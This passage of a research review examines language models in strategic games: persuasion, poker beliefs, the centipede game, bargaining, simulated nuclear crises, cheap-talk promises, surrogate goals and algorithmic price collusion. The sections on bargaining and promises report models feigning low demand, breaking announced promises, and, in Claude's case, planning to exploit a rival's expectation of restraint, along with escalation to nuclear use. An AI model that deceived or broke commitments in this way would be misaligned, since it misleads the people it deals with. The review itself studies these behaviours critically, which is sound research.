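A persuader that reveals facts at random succeeds against the program at most about 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out the program's values and knowledge. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, had found the same pattern with an older model, o1-preview, which succeeded in 78% of games when it could see the target's values and knowledge but wasn't significantly above chance when it couldn't.

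o3 did ask questions in the hidden games against the program, on average 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people. But it also made 5.3 disclosures per game, more than twice as many as people did. Since the target lacks only four facts and learning all four spoils the result, a persuader that discloses this much will often reveal something it should have kept back.

When the targets were people, o3 succeeded more often than human persuaders in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge. To see how o3 succeeded, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after the same disclosures. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. It asked an average of 0.4 questions in these games.

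People are easier to persuade than the program for reasons that have little to do with the persuader's skill at inferring mental states. They may volunteer what they care about, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. If two proposals look equally good, people can choose the one the persuader favors, whereas the program keeps its first choice. Gullibility alone doesn't explain the difference, because people with assigned values almost never chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose a better one.

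Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between what people say and do, without a causal model of the beliefs and desires behind their behaviour. They acknowledge other explanations, such as difficulty planning over several messages or dealing with a partner that gives terse replies. The failure against the program fits a planning problem well, since o3 was much better at choosing what to disclose when the prompt supplied the information it should have asked for.

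The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. The 94% success rate comes from only 18 games. In the experiment where targets had their own values, the researchers excluded more than half of all games because the target's first choice didn't fit the values they had reported in a survey.

### Scoring every decision

Even in a game without chance or hidden information, the player with the higher payoff isn't necessarily the better reasoner. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each loses 8, and if both choose B, each earns 1. If they choose differently, the player that chose A earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Against an opponent that chooses at random, the best response is B, which earns 0.5 on average, while the opponent averages 3.

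Liu and colleagues estimated the depth of reasoning that best explained each model's choices, with level 0 meaning random play. Under one version of the method, six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, each had an average level between about 0.7 and 1.1. The average rose for all six when the prompt included a record of earlier rounds. These models are now old. The fitted levels also describe only the models' choices and don't establish that they reasoned in that way.

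In card games, programs that play very differently can have the same average winnings. In the betting game described earlier, a caller facing an equilibrium bettor loses 1 on average whether it calls or folds. A program that always folds, one that always calls and one that calls two thirds of the time therefore all lose the same amount on average. A different bettor could exploit the program that always folds by always bluffing, and the one that always calls by never bluffing.

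In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) gave models two scores at every decision node. At each node, the model chose an action and, in a separate request, stated how likely it considered each possibility for the opponent's hidden information. The first score is the distance between the stated belief and the one that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, measured as the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. The second is whether the action was a best response to the model's stated belief.

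Suppose that, after a bet in the small game, a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bettor having a strong hand. The equilibrium probability is 0.75, so the distance is 0.15. Given this belief, calling is worth 2 − 4 × 0.9 = −1.6 and folding is worth −1, so the model should fold. If it calls and the bettor is bluffing, it wins 2. The call would count as a success in a win rate, although the belief was inaccurate and the action contradicted it.

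Kingston and colleagues tested three non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The models played two simple forms of poker, Liar's Dice with one die each, a bidding game with four cards, and a board game with hidden moves. Their opponents were a program that always bets, one trained through self-play, one that follows an equilibrium strategy, and one designed to respond optimally to equilibrium play. The models made about 1.2 million decisions in the main runs.

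On average, the models' stated beliefs were between 0.25 and 0.29 away from the equilibrium beliefs. Stating equal probabilities every time would have given a distance of about 0.34 or 0.35. But never updating the starting probabilities would have given a distance between 0.17 and 0.23, so by this measure the models would have done better to ignore their opponents' moves.

Between 39% and 53% of the actions were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for random actions. Some of that agreement was accidental, because a model that always plays the same move will sometimes make the best response. In games where a model's actions mostly varied with the situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral and 4 below for OLMo.

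The researchers also checked whether models ignored the situation altogether. They could test this in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium action varied. In 10 of these, the model always made the same choice when it had the same options, whatever else the prompt contained. A model like this still wins some hands, so its win rate may not reveal the problem.

Part of this rigidity arose because the researchers always took the models' most likely output. Among the 46 combinations they could check, allowing a little randomness reduced the number of completely rigid ones from 16 to 5. Giving the models a record of earlier hands also made their choices vary more in most cases. But none of the 30 tests of whether the models learned to exploit their opponents over time gave a clear result.

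The mismatch between beliefs and actions may also have arisen because the model was considering a different opponent when it acted. The prompt for beliefs included an instruction to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, but the prompt for actions did not include this instruction.

The equilibrium belief is also correct only for an opponent that plays the equilibrium strategy. Against a program that always bets, a bet carries no information about its hand, so the correct probability of a strong hand in the small game would stay at 0.5. A model that recognised this and answered 0.5 would be 0.25 away from the equilibrium figure, so it would score poorly despite being correct.

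### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or pass. It resembles the stopping game used earlier to explain level-k reasoning. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight language models on a version with six decisions:

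| Decision | Who decides | A's payoff if the decider takes | B's payoff if the decider takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

If B passes at the sixth decision, both players get nothing in one variant and half of the sum each in the other. In both variants, B does better by taking three quarters of the sum, which leaves A with 60. A can get 150 by taking at the fifth decision, so it takes there. B then takes at the fourth decision, because it gets 120 by taking and 50 by passing. The same reasoning applies back to the first decision, where A takes 30 and leaves B with 10. Both would have earned more if the game had reached the fifth decision.

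Backward induction may not be the best strategy against a real opponent. Suppose A passes at first and plans to take at the third decision. A gets 90 if B passes and 20 if B takes, so passing beats taking 30 immediately, on average, if the probability that B takes is below 6/7 (about 86%). An entirely self-interested player could therefore pass because it has a good model of an opponent that doesn't follow backward induction.

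Saponara and colleagues presented each model with all six decisions, telling it that the players had passed at every earlier one. This gave them each model's whole strategy, including its choices at points the game would not have reached because of its own earlier moves. They switched off the models' reasoning and read the probability of taking or passing from the first piece of text in each model's output.

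GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B chose to take with near certainty at most decision points, as backward induction recommends. But Nano and Qwen3.5-9B did badly on a test of the rules, with an overall success rate below 23%. Nano almost always failed the same question, so it may have understood the rest. Even so, a model that gets the rules wrong probably didn't reach the backward-induction answer by working through the game.

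The full GPT-5.4 model took with certainty from the third decision onwards. GPT-5.1, released less than six months earlier, passed at every decision in the variant that ends with equal shares. Predicting the other player can't explain its pass at the sixth decision, because nobody moves afterwards. Passing there gives B less than the 180 it would get by taking, so GPT-5.1's choice reflects either a tendency to share or a failure to compare the payoffs.

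The human data came from an earlier experiment with 164 people in the variant where both players could end with nothing and 162 in the variant with an equal split. People's choices varied more than the models', and the chance of an equal split made people more cooperative. Most models behaved similarly in both variants. Their probabilities of taking differed from the human ones by an average of 0.32 in the first variant and 0.46 in the second.

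The researchers then tried to make the models behave more like people by giving them individual participants' answers to a questionnaire on social value orientation, which measures how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff. Models with more generous profiles generally passed more often, and the average differences from human behaviour fell to 0.24 and 0.28. But in the variant that could end with nothing, flipping a coin at each decision came closer to the human pattern than six of the eight models did.

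These results are weak evidence of what models would do if they reasoned before answering. The researchers also didn't ask the models to predict the other player's moves, so a model that passed early may have expected the other player to pass too, or may not have considered the other player. Asking models for the probability that B would take at the second decision would help distinguish these cases.

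### Writing a whole policy in advance

A model can also write a policy before the game begins. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, combined this with fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. A language model first writes instructions in plain language for each player. It then repeats two steps:

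1. Summarise all the policies written so far for each player, as a stand-in for that player's average policy.
2. Write a new policy for each player as a best response to the summaries of the others.

After four rounds, the summary of a player's own policies becomes its final policy. The method avoids long chains of reasoning about what one player thinks another thinks, because each step requires a response to a given description and the accumulated policies already contain the players' reactions to one another.

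Shen and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a medium-sized open model, in 13 games and negotiations. They compared it with other ways of writing a policy, using the same model to carry out every policy. One score is the average payoff against the other methods. For the other, they froze a policy and had a language model rewrite an opposing policy over ten rounds to exploit it, then recorded the frozen policy's lowest payoff:

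| How the model wrote its policy | Average against other methods | Lowest against an adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Once, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Reviewing and revising its own policy | 0.477 | 0.348 |
| Reasoning explicitly about the opponent | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Responding to the opponent's latest policy | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Responding to the opponent's average policy | 0.533 | 0.421 |

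The lead over explicit reasoning about the opponent is negligible in the first column but clearer in the second. The attacker could exploit only the weaknesses that a language model found in ten rounds, so these scores may overstate how well the policies would resist exploitation.

A written summary may also be a poor substitute for a true average. Suppose a player has written one policy that always bluffs and another that never does. In fictitious play with whole policies, the opponent faces one of them for an entire match and could work out which. If the player instead follows a summary and bluffs half the time, it decides afresh in every hand, so earlier hands don't help the opponent predict the next bluff. The best response can be quite different in the two cases.

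The method fell furthest behind its simpler variant in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simpler variant, which responds only to the latest policy, scored 0.899 against the other methods and 0.469 against the attacker. The full method, which responds to the average, scored 0.500 and 0.125. Shen and colleagues explain that the simpler variant quickly settled on constant defection, which no opponent can exploit. The average also includes earlier policies, and an attacker could exploit any that cooperated.

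Responding to the average was also less useful in games without chance or hidden information. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles, this approach scored 0.485 against the other methods, while a policy that the same model wrote in one attempt scored 0.601. Shen and colleagues argue that a mixture of the opponent's past policies adds little in such games because a player can solve them one position at a time by backward induction.

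## Language models that bargain, promise and threaten

When two language models face each other, neither follows a known rule that researchers could use to score the other's forecasts. Researchers can still compare the outcome with an equilibrium, ask each model to forecast the other's next move, or compare a model's stated plans with its later actions.

### Alternating offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed how two players would divide a sum of money by taking turns to make offers. Suppose a buyer and a seller can together gain $100 from a deal. The buyer proposes a split. If the seller rejects it, the seller proposes next, and they alternate until someone accepts. Each round of delay cuts the value of a deal by 10% for both.

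Let x be the amount a player gets when it is their turn to propose. A seller that rejects the buyer's offer gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x now. The buyer therefore offers 0.9x and keeps the rest, so x = 100 − 0.9x, which gives x = 52.63. The seller accepts the remaining $47.37 at once.

If the players differ in patience, with discount factors δ_B for the buyer and δ_S for the seller, a buyer that proposes first gets a share of

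(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B δ_S).

With δ_B = 0.4 and δ_S = 0.9, the buyer gets only $15.63. The split depends entirely on what would happen after a rejection, even though nobody rejects an offer in this equilibrium, so an agent needs to predict responses it never sees to bargain this way.

Private information complicates the calculation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models negotiate the quantity of the goods to be sold and the total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller considered the two equally likely. Each knew the other's discount factor and that they had ten rounds to reach a deal.

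The seller can't propose Rubinstein's split because it doesn't know how much there is to divide. The best contract creates an expected surplus of about $2,161 if demand is high and $961 if it is low. A buyer with high demand may also gain by pretending that demand is low, especially if the buyer is impatient. Suppose δ_B = 0.4, δ_S = 0.9 and the buyer proposes first. Under Rubinstein's split, an honest buyer with high demand makes $338. If it poses as a buyer with low demand, it pays $2,011 for 40 units and resells them for about $2,400, making $389. If both discount factors are 0.9, it makes $1,137 by being honest and only $745 by posing.

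In the equilibrium that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark, a buyer with low demand can prove it by ordering slightly too little, which would cost a buyer with high demand more. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand accepts. A buyer with low demand rejects it and makes a counteroffer, and the seller infers from the rejection that demand is low. Negotiations last one round when the buyer opens and one or two when the seller does, for an average of 1.25.

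### Why the models took longer

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. After discounting for delay, they kept only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

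Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as a search for better terms. The providers' flagship models took more rounds than their weakest ones (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). But individual models don't fit this pattern well. Gemini-2.5-Flash, from the weakest tier, captured 98.7% in 2.45 rounds, while Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds to do equally well.

The models do not seem to have probed for the buyer's demand. Probing should have made negotiations longer when the seller had to open without knowing the demand, but they took 2.99 rounds on average, compared with 2.97 when the buyer opened. Buyers that opened usually revealed their demand at once, proposing an average of 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low, and the two sides then haggled over the price. Sellers that opened proposed 60.5 units on average, a compromise that suits neither kind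 of buyer and does little to show which kind the seller faces.

More reasoning also reduced the delay. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high, the average fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, but neither the undiscounted surplus nor its division changed significantly. The model therefore seems to have used at least some of the rounds as a substitute for thinking ahead.

Probing may still help an agent find out how far the other will give way. The equilibrium assumes that each player knows how the other would respond, but a language model has to guess. Liang and Xu found that deals took 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini than when they swapped roles, and that GPT-5.2 earned more as the seller. They conclude that the stronger model profits by holding out. But swapping roles changes the buyer as well as the seller. With GPT-5-mini as the buyer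 in both cases, GPT-5.2 earned $931 per deal as the seller and another copy of GPT-5-mini earned $777. The negotiations took almost the same time (2.46 and 2.43 rounds), so in this comparison the stronger seller earned more because of better offers rather than waiting.

A direct test of whether an agent was right to reject an offer would restart the negotiation from that offer many times. The rejection was a good decision if the agent's average discounted payoff exceeded the offer. However, the discount factors in the prompt may greatly overstate what a real firm would lose by waiting, because a round between two programs takes seconds. The models did respond to discounting. When Liang and Xu removed it, comparable negotiations lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

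Some of the older models failed at a much simpler kind of foresight. An agent that walks away from a negotiation earns zero, so it should never accept a loss, and the prompt included an explicit instruction not to. In 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements, one side had an expected loss. None of the flagship models made such an agreement with a copy of itself.

### Who gets the surplus

Patience moved the split in the direction theory predicts, but by much less. With an impatient buyer and a patient seller, the benchmark gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, and the models gave it 40.2%. With the roles reversed, the benchmark gives the buyer about 91%, and the models gave it 70.9%. The agents seem to have taken some account of how much each side would lose from a rejection, but to have stayed closer to an even split than the benchmark.

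The models also showed little sign of reasoning back from the ten-round limit. The benchmark shares are close to those for a game without a limit. With the limit, the player that proposes second also makes the last offer. If both discount factors are 0.9 and there is no private information, backward induction gives that player about $66 out of $100, compared with $47 without the limit. In the experiment, buyers averaged 54.1% when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. These averages are only weak evidence, because they include settings with an impatient player, where the limit matters much less.

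Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended that it was low, but not under the conditions that theory predicts. Liang and Xu had another language model classify each buyer's messages and private reasoning. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand buyers in 1.3% of theirs. The rate for high-demand buyers was 17.8% when both sides were patient and only 9.2% when the buyer had a discount factor of 0.4, the opposite of what the calculation above implies. The models apparently responded to the incentive to pretend without working out when pretending was worthwhile.

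The division also depended on who had made the model. When models faced copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The flagship models then negotiated with each other:

| Model | Buyer's share against a copy | Own share as buyer against the other two | Own share as seller against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
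| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max won a large share as a buyer against itself mostly because its copy conceded readily as a seller. A firm that tested its agent only against copies could therefore badly misjudge how the agent would do against a competitor's. An agent that predicts its opponent's moves by assuming the opponent would act as it would could make the same mistake. The three providers ranked in the same order when Liang and Xu let the models exchange only numerical offers, so persuasive language can't fully explain the ranking.

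A firm can also give its agent a discount factor that differs from its own. In Rubinstein's model, a buyer gets more if the seller believes the buyer is patient. But when the buyer's real factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt told both sides a lower factor, which made the buyer seem less patient. GPT-4o-mini gained about $278 per negotiation this way. The best instruction for an agent therefore depends on how models respond in practice, which can't be worked out from the equilibrium.

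Liang and Xu describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees let Claude agents buy and sell their personal belongings with no person involved during the bargaining. More capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. Liang and Xu found the same advantage within OpenAI's family of models but not across providers, where Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller despite being a flagship model. The prices alone don't show how the stronger agents got better deals. They may have predicted their counterparts better or started with bolder offers.

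### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, directly asked models for their forecasts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. The two models in each game moved simultaneously. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which could differ from the signal.

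The models chose from verbal descriptions of 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war. The table compares each model's forecasts with what its rivals did, and its signals with its own actions. A positive bias means rivals were more aggressive than the model expected.

| Model | Average forecast error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Actions within 50 points of signal |
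|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 50% |

Payne considers the models' predictions generally accurate, but the scale makes this hard to judge. Every option from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100, while neighbouring nuclear options can be 150 points apart. A model that predicts comprehensive sanctions (30) is still within 50 points if its rival launches a ground offensive (70). The errors would be easier to interpret if compared with those of a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the rival will repeat its last action.

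The most revealing forecasting mistakes came near deadlines. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models, but it escalated sharply in games with one and won six of eight. In one of those eight, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear test as a demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities, and won. In another game, Gemini recognised that GPT-5.2's earlier false alarms might hide a real strike, but also forecast something much milder than what followed.

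Backward induction would have helped here. The more aggressive side gains territory each turn, and the side with more territory at the deadline wins. A player that is behind near the end therefore has a lot to gain from a drastic move and little time left to suffer retaliation. Claude and Gemini relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved when many turns remained. They mentioned the danger in their reasoning but gave it too little weight in their forecasts, much as GPT-4 could predict an alternating partner's move but didn't act on the prediction.

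### Signals and threats

In Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time. When it chose actions scored between 200 and 500, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. In a private explanation that Payne quotes, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake.

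That explanation is evidence that Claude intended to surprise its rival on that turn, but it doesn't establish that Claude had been honest earlier to set up the surprise. As with Cicero's broken promises in Diplomacy, a sincere statement followed by a change of plan can look the same from outside as a planned deception. If Claude was building trust to use later, it should have become less careful about its signals when few turns remained to use it. Researchers could test this by varying the deadline.

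The rules also limited what a signal could achieve. A rival saw each signal only on the next turn, together with the action that had followed it, so a false signal couldn't mislead the rival about the current move. It could only affect how the rival interpreted later moves. Some mismatches between signal and action were accidental, because the simulation randomly made 5–15% of nuclear-level actions more severe. In one of Payne's main examples of a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, but an accident turned it into strategic nuclear war.

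Payne also counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Rivals de-escalated on the next turn in 27% of cases and otherwise held steady or escalated. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they worked, but this counts every case where the rival held steady as a failure, even if the threat was only meant to stop the rival from going further. Measuring the effect of threats would require knowing what rivals did in similar situations without one.

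### Does the escalation come from the scenario?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The scenarios encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that escalates in these scenarios may be following its instructions.

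League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own simulation of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the objective matters, but the researchers ran each version only a few times. The models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the difference from Payne's results could have more than one cause.

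Others blame the training data. League and Dawson cite Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that language models are trained on far more text about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. An earlier experiment gives some evidence that training matters. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight agents represented different countries and started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. With only one such model, though, other differences between the models could explain the result.

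Payne's best reply to the objection is that the models behaved differently under the same instructions. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly, so the scenario can't be the only cause of the models' behaviour. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so GPT-5.2's change in behaviour could partly be a response to other text in those scenarios. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would help separate the two effects.

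These objections weaken the case that language models are inclined to start nuclear wars. They matter less for the models' forecasts, because each model had to predict a rival playing under the same rules, whatever made that rival escalate.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

In Payne's games, a model that ignored its own signal could damage its reputation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that risk in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, which tested nine models in six one-round games. Every player publicly announced an action, then chose its real action in private, with no penalty for breaking the promise. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases.

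Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk. In one of the games, players contribute tokens to a pool that grows and benefits everyone. If each token returns only half its value to the player that gave it, a player does best to keep its tokens whatever the others do. A promise to contribute doesn't change that, just as the incumbent's threat in the entry game doesn't make a price war worth fighting.

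In other games, breaking a promise is worthwhile only if the other players keep theirs. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to bear a cost or everyone suffers a large loss. If three players have all promised to volunteer, each can avoid the cost by backing out, as long as at least one of the others volunteers. But if each of the other two backs out 56.6% of the time, there is a 32% chance that neither volunteers. A player deciding whether to break its promise should therefore consider whether the others are reasoning the same way. Shi and colleagues measure the gain from each broken promise by assuming that everyone else keeps theirs, so a broken promise they count as profitable might do badly against another copy of the same model.

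They also had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of broken promises, most of which showed no awareness that the model was breaking its word. This is more consistent with models calculating payoffs from the game's rules and treating their announcements as irrelevant than with models making promises to mislead.

But the researchers assigned every announcement so that all the models would face the same opportunities. The experiment therefore shows that an announcement has little effect on a model's later choice when someone else chose the announcement. Shi and colleagues expect that models would break their own promises too. This is plausible, but the rate could differ. A model that chooses its announcements might break fewer promises, because it could avoid promising what it doesn't intend to do, or more if it plans to exploit the others' trust.

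### Committing an agent's response to a threat

A threat depends on the target expecting the threatener to carry it out and the threatener expecting the target to give in. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to control how the target responds to threats. In their example, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. If the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, both Alice and Bob lose.

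A surrogate goal makes an agent also protect something its user doesn't care about. Bob tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat. This works only if the agent responds to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to 30% of threats about advertisements but only 10% of threats about burning money, Alice would do better to threaten the advertisements.

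The researchers tested several ways of producing this behaviour in 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than two other methods. One was to fine-tune the model to respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The other split the task into three separate requests. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat in the second request and responded to the rewritten version in the third. The three-request method also had the fewest side effects on the model's behaviour in other situations.

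Separating the requests helps because a model has good reason to refuse if a request reveals that the threat is harmless, even if its instructions say otherwise. The third request contains only the ordinary threat, so the model can't reconsider. The surrounding program enforces the commitment, so the model doesn't have to keep to a plan that it has reason to abandon once the threat arrives.

Alice also has to believe that the agent will respond this way, or she will go on threatening what Bob cares about. An announcement from the agent may not convince her, because models readily departed from their announcements in the promise experiments. Evidence about the program that controls the agent's responses could be more persuasive, as long as Bob can't secretly replace that program.

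## Pricing algorithms: forced deviations and market data

Competing firms can deter each other from cutting prices without communicating. For example, a shop may keep its price high because it expects a rival to match any cut. If programs set both prices, researchers can test whether one would match the other's cut by forcing the other to lower its price and recording the response. Some firms also use pricing software, so economists can study how prices changed after firms adopted it.

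### Why a price cut needs an answer

Suppose two firms set prices at the same time in every period, and each unit costs them 1 to make. In the model that most of these experiments use, a firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units. The cheaper firm sells more, but some customers stay with the dearer one and some buy from neither.

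In the one-period Nash equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7 on each product. Two separate firms could also charge 1.92, but either could then cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41.2 in that period, leaving its rival with 20.1.

If the rival never reacts, the firm should keep the lower price. But if both firms drop to 1.47 for one period before returning to 1.92, the firm gives up 11.4 in that period, more than the 7.5 it gained from the cut. A firm that expects this response has a reason to leave its price at 1.92. Prices can also stay high because neither firm has discovered that a cut would be profitable. The record of prices would look the same in either case.

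### Forcing an algorithm to cut its price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this game with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of every action in every situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, and the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm moves the entry for the price it has just charged towards

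this period's profit + 0.95 × the highest entry for the new situation.

The second term lets the table reflect a rival's response, since a cut that starts a price war leads to a situation with low entries. The algorithm picks the price with the highest entry, apart from random exploration that fades over time. It doesn't work out the rival's response when it makes that choice.

The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of algorithms for each setting. Each pair ran until neither algorithm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took between several hundred thousand and several million periods. The researchers measured the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level. The gain ranged from 70% to 90% depending on the speed of learning and the amount of exploration, and was 85% in the main setting. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

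Calvano and colleagues then held the learned policies fixed and forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period before letting it return to its own policy. When both algorithms had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices mostly returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it, typically by 3–4%.

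They interpret this as punishment. After a small cut, both algorithms charged even less than the forced price, which a simple drift back to their usual prices would not easily explain. The profit gain also depended on patience, as the theory of punishment predicts. When each period counted only 0.35 times as much as the one before, the gain fell to 16%, and rounding prices to the 15 allowed values could account for about 12%.

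In about half of the pairs, each policy was a best response to the other in the situations that came up. The policies almost never formed a subgame perfect equilibrium, which also requires best responses in the situations that did not come up.

### High prices without a threat

Learning algorithms can also raise prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which algorithms chose quantities instead of prices. The algorithms that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted their output even more than the others, although they could not punish a rival or be deterred by punishment.

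Unfinished learning is one possible reason that algorithms keep prices high. If exploration fades too soon, an algorithm may judge a price cut by a few early trials, when its rival was still choosing prices almost at random. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain it, and "spurious" when the algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut. It derives one way that Q-learning firms can get locked into spurious collusion, but also identifies policies with real punishments, such as grim triggers.

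Algorithms can also fall into step. Suppose each firm in the example can charge only 1.92 or 1.47, with these profits:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

The lower price earns a firm more whatever its rival does. But suppose the rival charges the same price as the firm 80% of the time, whichever price the firm charges. The firm's average profit is then 0.8 × 33.7 + 0.2 × 11.8 = 29.3 at the high price and 0.8 × 22.3 + 0.2 × 36.8 = 25.2 at the low one. An algorithm that compares these averages will favor the high price, even without any threat from the rival.

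Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe a mechanism of this kind, which they call spontaneous coupling. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that they proved this mechanism cannot sustain high prices if the algorithms update their estimates for every price in every period, including prices they didn't charge. In the example, a firm that calculated what both prices would have earned against its rival's actual price would find that 1.47 always earns more.

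### What a forced price rise reveals

A forced price cut alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because policies with no punishment scheme can also make prices drop and then recover. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) therefore trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, reproduced the original result, and ran further tests with learning switched off.

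They first forced an algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. A higher price helps the rival, so a strategy meant to deter undercutting wouldn't need to punish it. Yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, much as it did when the algorithm's price was cut. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had found the same in earlier work. The result doesn't rule out punishment entirely, because a strategy could punish any departure from the usual prices.

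The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. In 914 of the pairs, the two policies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 situations, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues saw this in 92% of their pairs and interpreted it as cooperation restarting after a punishment. But pairs of random tables also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 periods instead of 5.

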